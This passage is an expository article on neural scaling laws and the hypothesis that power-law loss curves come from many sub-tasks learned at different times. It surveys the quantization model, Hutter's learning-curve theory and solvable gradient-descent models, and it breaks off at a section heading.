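# Can neural scaling laws be explained by mixtures of easy and hard sub-tasks?

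## Scaling curves and the sub-task explanation

Neural scaling laws are empirical regularities that relate a neural network's error to the number of its adjustable weights, the amount of training data and the length of training. When researchers increase one of these and keep the others plentiful, the error falls smoothly, following a simple formula called a power law over several orders of magnitude. Why it does so is still an open question. One proposed explanation is that the network has a great many separate sub-tasks to learn and learns each of them fairly suddenly, the common or easy ones first and the rare or hard ones last. The smooth curve is the average of all these small jumps.

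### Loss

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn by predicting text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers call this stage pre-training to distinguish it from any later tuning for conversation or other uses.

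The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.61. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a network that gave them all equal probability would score about 10.8. A model's loss is the average over a large sample of text, so it combines very different predictions, such as a closing bracket, a surname and the answer to a sum, into one number.

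No network can bring the loss down to zero, because text is only partly predictable. After "she poured herself a cup of", several continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. The loss that remains with unlimited resources is called the irreducible loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text, which is the uncertainty in the text itself. The power law describes the loss above this level, which is the only part a network can still reduce.

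### Power laws

A quantity falls as a power law in x when it equals a constant times x^(−α), where α is called the exponent. Multiplying x by ten multiplies the quantity by 10^(−α) whatever the starting point, so a larger exponent means a faster fall.

Three resources matter here. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), D the number of training tokens or samples, and S the number of training steps, each step being one update of the weights. Their exponents are α_N, α_D and α_S. For parameters the law reads

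L(N) − L∞ = A · N^(−α_N),

where L∞ is the irreducible loss and A a constant; the laws for D and S have the same form. If training passes over its data only once, D is simply S times the number of tokens in each step, and the two grow together. They come apart when training repeats its data.

Hoffmann and colleagues put parameters and data into one formula, with the irreducible loss as its first term. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-fitted that formula to 240 training runs whose values they read off a published figure, and obtained

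L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

With unlimited data, the last term becomes zero, leaving the following values. The bottom row is an extrapolation because the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

| Parameters N | Loss (nats) | Gap above 1.8172 | Loss relative to the row above | Gap relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.613 | 0.796 | – | – |
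| 1 billion | 2.174 | 0.357 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 billion | 1.978 | 0.160 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 1.889 | 0.072 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The gap shrinks by the same factor in every row, so it forms a straight line with slope −0.348 on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The slope of the loss itself flattens from about −0.08 between the first two rows to about −0.02 between the last two, because the constant 1.8172 makes up more and more of the total. A straight line fitted to the raw losses would therefore give an exponent that is far too small. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents more than twofold in practice.

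Researchers cannot observe the irreducible loss directly, so they estimate it in the same fit as the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 from a subset of the same runs. The estimates differed because the original fitting program had stopped before it converged. A theory that predicts the exponent therefore has to match a value that depends on the estimated irreducible loss.

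There is better evidence that the curves are power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power-law fits with exponential ones, which level off much faster. For loss against data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case they studied. For loss against parameters, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This rules out the exponential, the simplest alternative, but other slowly falling curves remain possible.

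### How researchers found the regularity

Long before large language models, theorists derived power laws for how error falls with more training examples, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. In 2001, Banko and Brill published what looks like a power law for a program that chose between easily confused words. The first broad survey was *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They used roughly 50 years of processor time to train networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four, with α_D mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, well below what they expected from theory. Better network designs lowered the curve without changing its slope. They also described the curve on either side of the power law. With very little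 data a network does no better than guessing, and with enough data the curve must flatten at the irreducible error, though they reached this flat region only on toy problems.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the work to transformers, the design behind most current language models. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed smooth power laws in parameters, data and computation. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. This factor applied to the whole loss because their formula had no irreducible term. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the bulk properties of a gas while ignoring most molecular detail, and hoped for a theory of the underlying detail in neural networks. The sub-task explanation is one attempt at such a theory.

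Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and revised the earlier advice, concluding that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as computation increases. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same amount of computation.

All of these language-model curves describe loss in pre-training or the equivalent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is the best choice only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that takes less compute to run train a smaller one for much longer. Loss also does not reliably predict performance on particular tasks, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as a continuing difficulty: many tasks improve with scale, but some get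 worse, and others get worse before they recover. Gains from later training, or from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, follow their own curves, and an explanation of pre-training loss may not apply to them.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that the general performance of large models improves smoothly and predictably with scale, while performance on a specific task can change abruptly. For example, models may fail at some kind of arithmetic at every size up to a point, and a somewhat larger one may succeed. Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this. They compared it to an economy, where one can't tell from the smooth overall growth which particular inventions drive it.

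The two observations are arithmetically compatible. Suppose a new ability lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million. The average loss then falls by 0.000005 nats, which is too little to see on a graph. Thousands of such drops could occur without any one of them being visible in the average. If the sum of these drops does follow a power law closely, that still needs explaining, because no single drop resembles a power law.

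Some of the suddenness may come from how people score tests. If an answer takes ten tokens and only a fully correct answer counts, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.80 to 0.98 raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.11 to 0.82 (treating the tokens as independent). Steady progress on each token then looks like a jump in the test score. In a short talk, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) conceded that the claim of qualitative changes with scale had become "slightly controversial". Jumps in the loss on particular tokens would be better evidence than jumps in test scores, because the loss reflects partial progress. The puzzle remains, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) still contrasts abrupt capabilities with a smoothly falling pre-training loss.

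### The sub-task explanation

Someone learning Italian by reading newspapers might look up every unknown word. Each word goes from unknown to known within a few days, but the reader learns common words first, because they appear on every page, and may not learn the name for a part of a sailing boat for years. The number of lookups per page falls gradually, and more and more slowly, because each newly learned word tends to be rarer than the last and saves fewer lookups. A graph of lookups per page would show a smooth curve that doesn't reveal when the reader learned any particular word.

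According to the explanation, a network's loss behaves like the stops per page, with sub-tasks in place of words. These sub-tasks are facts, rules and skills that the network can learn separately. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that predicting text requires many of them. Guessing the next word in a conversation between two physicists takes some physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes addition. Michaud's talk adds the example of continuing a numbered sequence. The paper's quantization model, the best-known version of the explanation, treats each sub-task as either learned or not learned.

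The explanation makes three claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. **The task splits into parts.** The loss has to be, at least roughly, a sum of contributions that the network can reduce one at a time. If every improvement helped a little with every prediction, there would be no parts to count.
2. **The network learns the parts at different points.** Each sub-task has a learning time, a value of N, D or S around which its share of the loss mainly disappears. For the picture of separate jumps to be right, each disappearance must be brief compared with the whole span of learning times.
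3. **The spread of those points is heavy-tailed.** A substantial share of the loss has to sit in sub-tasks that the network learns enormously later than the typical one. If all the learning times fell within a factor of ten of each other, the loss would drop in that range and then lie flat. A power law needs every tenfold increase to remove the same fraction of what is left, which for the table above is 55 percent.

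The third claim does the most to determine the shape of the scaling curve, because the first two fit almost any falling curve if the learning times are chosen to suit. A more serious difficulty for the explanation is that a smooth total is weak evidence for separate jumps, since many gradual improvements can add up to exactly the same curve. Evidence for the first two claims therefore has to come from single tokens, single skills or the inner workings of a network, rather than from the average. The third claim also leaves open why the tail is heavy. A sub-task may be learned late because the training data rarely call for it or because it is hard to learn, and versions of the explanation differ on which reason they use.

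### What forecasters would gain

Companies plan expensive training runs by extrapolating these curves. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that the laws make such investments less risky, even though no one can say precisely how a model will do on a given task. Without a mechanism, however, extrapolating means trusting that a straight line will stay straight. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws. They also showed that two of the laws contradict each other if extended to around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens (give or take a factor of ten), so at least one must fail by that scale.

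If the sub-task explanation is right, the curve continues as long as unlearned sub-tasks remain with the right spread of learning times. It would flatten early if those sub-tasks ran out, and its slope could change if developers changed the mixture of data. Hestness and colleagues had already made a similar point when they wrote that beating the power law would require models to learn more concepts from successively less data. Barkeshli and colleagues see a practical use for knowing what sets the exponents, since it might also help researchers learn how far they can raise them.

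Particular abilities are harder to predict than average loss. The average curve shows how much loss remains, but not which sub-tasks it comes from. Small models also give little warning, since their scores on a task can look the same at every size until the ability appears. The sub-task explanation suggests estimating when a network will learn the sub-task behind an ability from how often the training data require it, or from how hard it is. That works only if networks learn sub-tasks in a fairly stable order. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that capabilities emerge randomly as well as abruptly. To the extent that chance sets the timing, even a complete list of sub-tasks would allow only rough predictions of when abilities will appear.

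## When a sum of easy and hard tasks gives a power law

Whether many separate drops add up to a power law is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is the same for neural networks, financial markets and water leaving the heart. Let t stand for effort, meaning whichever of N, D and S is in short supply. The gap above the irreducible loss is then

G(t) = w_1 · g(r_1 t) + w_2 · g(r_2 t) + w_3 · g(r_3 t) + …

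Here w_k is the weight of sub-task k, the loss it causes while the network cannot do it, and r_k is the rate at which the network learns it. The function g starts at 1 and falls to 0, mostly around r_k t = 1, so the network takes a time of about 1/r_k to learn sub-task k. Usually g is an exponential, which makes each term w_k · e^(−r_k t). This form applies when every unit of effort has the same chance of success, as when a reader waits to meet a rare word for the first time.

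### Why a few exponentials are not enough

On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, but an exponential gets steeper as t increases. Its slope is −r_k t, which is close to 0 well before the learning time, −1 at the learning time, and −10 at ten times the learning time.

Adding a second exponential gives two steep drops with a nearly flat stretch between them. Suppose two sub-tasks each contribute half of an initial loss of 1 and have learning times of 1 and 100. The total loss falls to 0.48 by t = 5 and is still 0.45 at t = 10. It then falls to 0.18 at t = 100 and 0.00002 at t = 1,000.

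Carefully spaced exponentials do better over a limited range. Bassingthwaighte and Beard (1995), in *Fractal 15O-water washout from the heart*, approximated t^(−2) between t = 1 and t = 100 with four exponentials, each 4.6 times slower than the one before. Bochud and Challet (2008), in *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials*, wanted an efficient way to compute long-memory averages of market volatility. In their scheme, each extra exponential extends the range of good fit by a constant factor, and for an exponent of 2 the best number was about 1.7 exponentials per tenfold increase in range. Beyond the time scale of the slowest exponential, the sum falls below the power law. A few exponentials can therefore imitate a power law well, but their weights and rates have to follow a strict pattern, and a power law that never ends needs infinitely many.

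### The heavy tail

With very many sub-tasks, an integral can replace the sum. Let ρ(r) be the density of weight at rate r, so that sub-tasks with rates between r and r + dr carry a total weight of ρ(r) dr. Suppose that ρ(r) = C · r^(b−1), with b greater than zero. Substituting u = rt gives

∫ C · r^(b−1) · e^(−rt) dr = C · t^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) · e^(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · t^(−b),

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The last integral no longer contains t. It is just a number, the gamma function Γ(b), so what remains is a power law with exponent b.

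The density needs this form only near r = 0, because sub-tasks with rates above some value δ contribute at most their weight times e^(−δt), which soon becomes negligible compared with t^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, proves the corresponding result for repeated attempts at test questions. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density behaves like r^(b−1) near zero.

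A density that is uniform between 0 and 1 has b = 1 and gives a loss proportional to 1/t. The power law eventually ends if the slowest rate is above zero, however small it is. For example, if the slowest rate is 0.01, the loss eventually falls at least as fast as e^(−0.01t).

A smaller exponent b means a heavier tail of slow sub-tasks. If b = 0.3 and rates lie between 0 and 1, the share of the loss in sub-tasks with rates below r is r^0.3. Sub-tasks over a thousand times slower than the fastest account for 13 percent of the loss, and those over a million times slower account for 1.6 percent. The average learning time, weighted by loss, is infinite. With b = 2, sub-tasks over a thousand times slower than the fastest would account for only one millionth of the loss.

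The shape of the individual drops has little effect on the total. If each sub-task is learned in a single step at t = 1/r, the integral gives C · t^(−b)/b instead of C · Γ(b) · t^(−b). For b = 0.3, this total is about 11 percent higher at every t, and its slope on a log-log plot is the same.

### Ten times harder, half the weight

Discrete classes of sub-tasks give the same result without calculus. Suppose the easiest class takes effort 1 and accounts for half of the loss, the next takes effort 10 and accounts for a quarter, the next takes effort 100 and accounts for an eighth, and so on. If the network learns each class in a single step, every tenfold increase in effort lets it learn one more class and halves the remaining loss. The exponent b must then satisfy 10^(−b) = 1/2, so b = log10(2) ≈ 0.30.

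With exponential drops instead of steps, the total obeys

G(10t) = ½ · G(t) + ½ · e^(−10t).

Multiplying the effort by ten brings each class to the level of progress that the next easier class had reached before, with half that class's weight. The last term comes from the easiest class and is negligible from t = 1 onward. The table shows the loss as a share of the starting loss, first for infinitely many classes and then for only six, the hardest of which takes effort 100,000.

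| Effort t | Endless ladder | Relative to the row above | Six classes | Relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.659 | – | 0.643 | – |
| 10 | 0.329 | 0.50 | 0.314 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.50 | 0.0057 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.0000007 | 0.0001 |

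Between the rows, the endless ladder stays within about 4 percent of a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though neighboring classes are a factor of ten apart. One class per order of magnitude can therefore produce a smooth scaling curve, so a smooth curve isn't evidence that the sub-tasks are numerous or finely graded.

A different ratio of weights gives a different exponent. If each class had 45 percent of the weight of the one before, the exponent would be 0.35, as in the parameter term that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes the general mechanism as the composition of two exponential relationships. From one class to the next, difficulty grows by a constant factor and weight shrinks by a constant factor, so weight is a power of difficulty. Both relationships must be exponential to give a power law. If the weights halved from class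 to class but the efforts were 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the loss would halve with each added unit of effort, which is exponential decay.

In the six-class column, the power law ends once the hardest class is learned and the loss collapses, but the curve starts to steepen much earlier. The ratio has already fallen to 0.45 by t = 1,000, although the hardest class isn't learned until t is a hundred times larger. Stopping at six classes lowers the loss by a nearly constant 1/64 over most of the range, and overestimating the irreducible loss by 1/64 would produce the same bend. A downward bend in a measured curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is running out of hard sub-tasks.

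### From frequencies to exponents

In the ladder, difficulty and weight are separate assumptions. If sub-tasks differ only in how often they occur in the data, frequency sets both. A sub-task with frequency f causes a share f of the errors, and it typically takes about 1/f samples to appear. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyzes the simplest case, a learner that memorizes each item the first time it appears. The expected error after D samples is the sum of f_k · (1 − f_k)^D over all items k, since an item causes an error only if it was absent from all D samples and then appears in the next one.

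The table compares three distributions. Its last column gives the loss as a function of n, the number of sub-tasks the network has learned, starting with the most common. This column is the relevant one if something other than data limits how many sub-tasks the network can learn.

| Frequency of the k-th sub-task | Loss left after D samples | Loss left after the n commonest |
|---|---|---|
| equal, 1/m for each of m | about e^(−D/m) | 1 − n/m |
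| proportional to e^(−γk) | about 1/(γD) | e^(−γn) |
| Zipf, proportional to k^(−(1+α)) | proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)) | proportional to n^(−α) |

If all sub-tasks are equally frequent, they are all learned at the same rate. None are learned at rates near zero, so there is no power law. If the frequency of the k-th most common sub-task is instead proportional to e^(−γk), the sub-tasks still missing after D samples are mostly those with frequencies below 1/D, and their total frequency is proportional to 1/D. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3/γ new sub-tasks, and each group of that size has a tenth of the total frequency of the one before. The loss therefore falls as a power law in the amount of data and exponentially in the number of sub-tasks learned.

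If sub-task frequencies follow Zipf's law, the loss is a power law in both the number of sub-tasks learned, n, and the number of training samples, D. The sub-tasks beyond the n-th have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−α), so the loss falls as n^(−α). Learning the n-th sub-task takes a number of samples proportional to n^(1+α), so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)). The loss therefore falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 1, the loss falls as D^(−0.5), and halving it takes four times the data. For α = 0.1, the loss falls as D^(−1/11), and halving it takes 2,048 times the data.

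These results agree with the condition on ρ(r). Exponential frequencies spread the weight evenly over small rates, so b = 1. Zipf frequencies give a density proportional to r^(−1/(1+α)), so b = α/(1+α).

Hutter also found that frequencies falling even faster than exponentially still give a rough 1/D law, provided that infinitely many items have some chance of appearing. An exponent of 1 therefore needs little explanation, but the much smaller exponents measured on neural networks do need explaining. If frequency alone set the rates, the data exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues mostly found would require α between about 0.08 and 0.54. Because a real data set is finite, its error curve must eventually become exponential, at a rate set by the rarest item. Hutter saw the start of this with word frequencies from a text file, where the error at large D fell faster than the fitted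 power law.

### Bernstein's theorem and the weakness of a good fit

The problem with this mathematics is that it applies too broadly. A function is completely monotone if it is never negative and its successive derivatives alternate in sign, so the function falls, the fall slows, the slowing weakens, and so on. Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928 that every completely monotone function on t ≥ 0 is a mixture of exponentials e^(−rt) with non-negative weights. Power laws belong to this class. The power law (1 + t)^(−b), for example, is the mixture in which the rate r has density r^(b−1) · e^(−r) / Γ(b).

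We can write a power law as a sum over easy and hard sub-tasks whether or not such sub-tasks exist. For example, when the molecules of a gas disappear by reacting in pairs, collisions become rarer as the gas thins out, and the concentration falls as 1/(1 + t) in suitable units. By Bernstein's theorem, this curve is also a mixture of exponential decays at different rates, some very slow, even though the molecules are identical and none is harder to remove than another. Similarly, a network's loss could follow a power law because all of its learning slows down together.

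Allowing sudden drops makes the problem worse, because drops at unrestricted learning times can add up to any falling curve. A sum of exponentials at least cannot level off and then fall steeply again.

Even if we know that the loss is a mixture, we can hardly recover its parts from the total. An infinite series of separate classes and a continuous density with the same exponent give curves that differ by only a few percent, which measurement noise can easily hide. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, describe a related difficulty in fitting sums of several power laws to small pilot runs. Over a narrow range of scales, the terms are nearly interchangeable, so slight noise in the data produces severe errors when extrapolating. The total also depends only on the density of weight over learning times, so we cannot use it to distinguish a thousand small sub-tasks from one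 large one with the same learning time, or a rare sub-task from a difficult one.

### Evidence that would count

Psychologists have faced the same ambiguity in human learning, where average performance improves with practice roughly as a power law, and they have examined it by looking at individual people. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis by Heathcote and co-workers of 475 subjects in 24 skill-learning experiments. An exponential fitted the individual curve better than a power law in more than 80 percent of cases, so averaging had favored the power law. However, Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted them significantly better than a single one. Splitting up an average can therefore show that it is misleading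 even when the parts are not exponential.

The equivalent test for neural networks is to measure learning times separately and then check whether they reproduce the total loss. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe three explanations that such a test has to distinguish. The power law could come from the overall dynamics of training, from a separate power law in each token's loss, or from the network learning different tokens at different points. They fit an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and take its midpoint as the learning time. They then replace the individual drops with one average shape and compute the slope of the total loss from the learning times alone.

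The test replaces each token's loss curve with the same narrow shape, shifted to that token's measured learning time, because the original curves would add up to the total under any theory. If the replacement curves also add up to the total, then the spread of learning times accounts for its shape. No narrow shape would fit if each token's loss declined slowly throughout training.

Predicting one token may take several skills, so tokens are still not sub-tasks. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss on each example further, according to the directions in which the network's weights move, and grouped examples whose losses changed together. On three-digit addition, grouping by the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions, and grouping by the split curves also recovered carrying. We know independently that addition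 involves carrying, so the match is evidence that the groups are real. Without a similar outside check, groups found in ordinary text may only be a convenient way of sorting curves.

Predicting the loss curve before training would be stronger evidence than reconstructing it afterward. If frequency sets the learning times, counting the sub-tasks in the data should give the order in which they are learned and the scaling exponent, without any fitted parameters. Researchers can then test this by changing the data. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 in a Zipf distribution should reduce the exponent for data from 0.50 to 0.33, and deleting every sub-task rarer than one in a million should make the loss fall exponentially after a few million samples.

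## Models in which separate pieces are learned one at a time

A list of weights and learning times is enough to compute a scaling curve, but a model of learning must also define the pieces and explain why a network learns each one when it does. Several models assume that the k-th most useful piece accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^(−(1+α)). They differ in how much data, training or network capacity they assume each piece requires.

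### Memorizing labels

With a fixed number of parameters and far more examples than parameters, the exponent is normally 1/2 or 1, depending on how one measures error. Smaller exponents therefore seemed to require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something left to learn. Hutter designed the memorizing learner, in effect a lookup table, to get around this obstacle. Its data are an endless list of items, such as words, each with a fixed label.

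The same data model predates the work on neural scaling. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, points out that it matches his earlier "Santa Fe process", in which each token consists of a number k and the kth bit of a fixed, infinite sequence. Each token can be read as a statement of fact, and a text may repeat facts in any order but never contradicts itself. Dębowski also relaxes the assumption that the facts in a text are drawn independently, and derives neural scaling from Zipf's law for a broader class of sources whose statistics stay the same over time. A central step is Heaps' law, which says that the number of different items in a text of D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)).

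Real labels are noisy because the same context can have several continuations. Hutter finds that noise adds two terms to the loss. One is the irreducible loss. The other comes from estimating probabilities instead of copying labels, and it falls as 1/D for cross-entropy. The power law from Zipf frequencies is unchanged, and because its exponent is below 1, it dominates the estimation term when D is large. For a finite list of items, however, noise changes the decay of the loss from exponential to 1/D.

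Hutter's model is a lookup table, which can't generalize. He calls it totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning but maintains that it captures a true reason for the observed data scaling. If all possible inputs could be divided in advance into cells of similar cases, the analysis would still apply, with each cell treated as one item. But Hutter thinks it more plausible that the right division depends on the amount of data, which would change the scaling.

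### The quantization model

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues makes that division in advance, with skills as the cells. They define a quantum as an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or performs some other basic skill. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. **Discreteness.** Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not learned. The network's performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
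2. **Order.** Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so they have a natural order, and an optimally trained network learns them in that order. Scaling up adds further quanta from the same list.
3. **Power-law frequencies.** The k-th quantum helps with a randomly chosen prediction with probability p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α), where the zeta function ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

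The simplest version also assumes that every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. (A polygenic prediction depends on several.) Suppose that a prediction has an average loss of b before the network learns its quantum and a afterward. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

L_n = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Replacing the second sum with an integral gives

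L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α · ζ(1+α)) · n^(−α).

The irreducible loss is therefore a, and the reducible loss falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned. For α = 0.5, learning the first quantum removes 38 percent of the reducible loss. About 8 percent remains after 100 quanta and about 0.8 percent after 10,000.

### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

Nobody can count quanta directly, so the model needs to convert n into N, D and S. Each conversion takes an extra assumption.

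For parameter scaling, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for n = N/C quanta, so the gap falls as N^(−α) and α_N = α. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that storing the capital of France takes as many parameters as storing the rules of long division.

For scaling with data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains a threshold number τ of examples that use it. A set of D samples contains about D · p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the quantum n for which D · p_n = τ. The rest of the calculation for Zipf frequencies is the same, with D/τ in place of D, and gives α_D = α/(1+α).

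Hutter's table has a threshold of τ = 1, and a higher threshold makes learning more sudden. The chance that a random sample includes enough examples of an item rises from 10 to 90 percent as the sample grows by a factor of 22 when τ = 1, but only 1.3 when τ = 100. Scaling curves also vary less from one sample to the next when the threshold is high.

When a network sees each example only once, the time that gradient descent takes may matter more than the information in the data. The third assumption is that learning quantum k takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. Michaud and colleagues consider this plausible because rarer quanta have weaker gradients, but they do not derive it. Under this assumption, the exponent for steps is the same as the exponent for samples, α_S = α/(1+α). In their experiments on artificial puzzles, the number of steps grew somewhat more slowly than 1/p_k.

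For α = 0.5, the exponents are 1/2 for parameters and 1/3 for data and steps. To cut the loss gap to a tenth, the network has to learn 100 times as many quanta, which takes 100 times the parameters. The rarest of these quanta is 100^1.5 = 1,000 times rarer than the rarest one learned before, so learning it takes 1,000 times the data.

The three assumptions predict that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N) whatever the value of α, so data exponents should always be smaller than parameter exponents. A different rule for how many parameters or examples a quantum requires would break this relation even if all three hypotheses were true.

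### When quanta bring unequal gains

The derivation also assumed that every quantum improves the predictions that use it by the same amount, b − a. Michaud and colleagues work out two alternatives, both for the case where each quantum predicts one particular token.

In one, a network that lacks the quantum falls back on the token's overall frequency, so its loss is −log p_k. After learning the quantum it predicts the token perfectly. Rare quanta now bring larger gains than common ones, because the fallback is worse for rare tokens, and the gap becomes

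constant × n^(−α) + another constant × n^(−α) · log n.

They note that the result is still approximately a power law for very large n, but its slope on logarithmic axes approaches α slowly. If α = 0.5, the formula gives a slope of 0.44 after a million quanta. If α = 0.1, which is closer to the small exponents of many language models, the slope at that point is only 0.06, so someone who read α directly off the curve would underestimate it by about 40 percent.

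In the other alternative, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor. The gain is then the same for every quantum, and the gap is again a power law in n with no logarithmic term.

### Learning order from gradient descent

The quantization model assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive this order for a simplified network. They write its output as a sum of terms a_k · b_k · g_k. Here g_k is a function that already performs skill k correctly, and the network only has to raise the product a_k · b_k from near 0 to its target, which we can set to 1. Using two parameters per skill imitates the layers of a real network, where the progress of one layer speeds up the next. If the product starts at a small value r, then after S steps with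 learning rate η it equals

1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) · e^(−2η · p_k · S)).

This is an S-shaped curve. Frequency and training time enter only through the product p_k · S, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times more slowly. The rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k therefore follows from the training dynamics. The rise is sudden because the starting value is small. With r = 0.001, a skill goes from 10 to 90 percent of its target while the training time slightly less than doubles.

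The exponents for parameters, data and steps are the same as in the quantization model. Nam and colleagues add an exponent for computation, which they take to be parameters times steps. The best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train just long enough to learn every skill that fits into the network, which gives an exponent of α/(α+2). For α = 0.5, the exponent is 0.2, so cutting the gap tenfold takes 100,000 times the computation, from the 100 times more parameters and 1,000 times more steps found above.

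Building in the functions g_k removes the hardest part of learning, discovering the skills, and prevents the skills from interfering with each other. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) drops both simplifications. A "teacher" network adds up the responses of many neurons to random inputs with d coordinates. Each neuron responds along its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and has its own strength a_k. A "student" network has to learn these directions by gradient descent on fresh examples, given only the inputs and the teacher's outputs.

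Each student neuron starts out almost perpendicular to every teacher direction. For the response functions that Ren and colleagues consider, the gradient there is close to zero, so the neuron turns slowly for a long time. As it turns toward a direction, the gradient grows, and the neuron soon aligns with that direction. They prove that the student makes almost no progress on each direction until a particular learning time, around which it learns the direction almost completely. The length of this transition becomes negligible compared with the learning time as d grows.

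The student neurons do interact, because the same direction can attract several of them. The directions are still learned at separate times because each one stops contributing to the error once the student has learned it, and so no longer interferes with learning the rest. The order isn't completely fixed, since the time to learn a direction depends on both the strength of its teacher neuron and how close the nearest student neuron happened to start.

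With squared error, a neuron of strength a_k contributes a loss proportional to a_k². If this contribution falls as k^(−(1+α)), the strength falls as k^(−(1+α)/2), and Ren and colleagues find that the learning time is proportional to 1/a_k at a fixed learning rate. The scaling exponent for training steps is therefore 2α/(1+α), twice the value in the quantization model. The exponents differ because sub-tasks in this model are weak, playing a small part in every example, while those in the quantization model are rare and absent from most examples. A sub-task with a 100 times smaller share of the loss takes 10 times as long to learn if it is weak and 100 times as long if it is rare. Two data sets with the same distribution of loss over sub-tasks can therefore have different scaling exponents.

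The table compares the models. The last column gives the increase in data or steps needed to cut the gap to a tenth of its size when α = 0.5.

| Model | Piece | Learning time of piece k | α_D or α_S | α_N | Data or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | labeled item | k^(1+α) | α/(1+α) | – | × 1,000 |
| Michaud and colleagues | quantum | k^(1+α) | α/(1+α) | α | × 1,000 |
| Nam and colleagues | built-in skill | k^(1+α) | α/(1+α) | α | × 1,000 |
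| Ren and colleagues | neuron direction | k^((1+α)/2) | 2α/(1+α) | α | × 32 |

These proofs cover small, idealized networks. Ren and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, perpendicular directions, and far fewer teacher neurons than input coordinates. The proofs show that gradient descent can learn a heavy-tailed list of sub-tasks in sudden steps that add up to a power law, but they don't show that a language model learns from text this way.

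### How much room a fact takes

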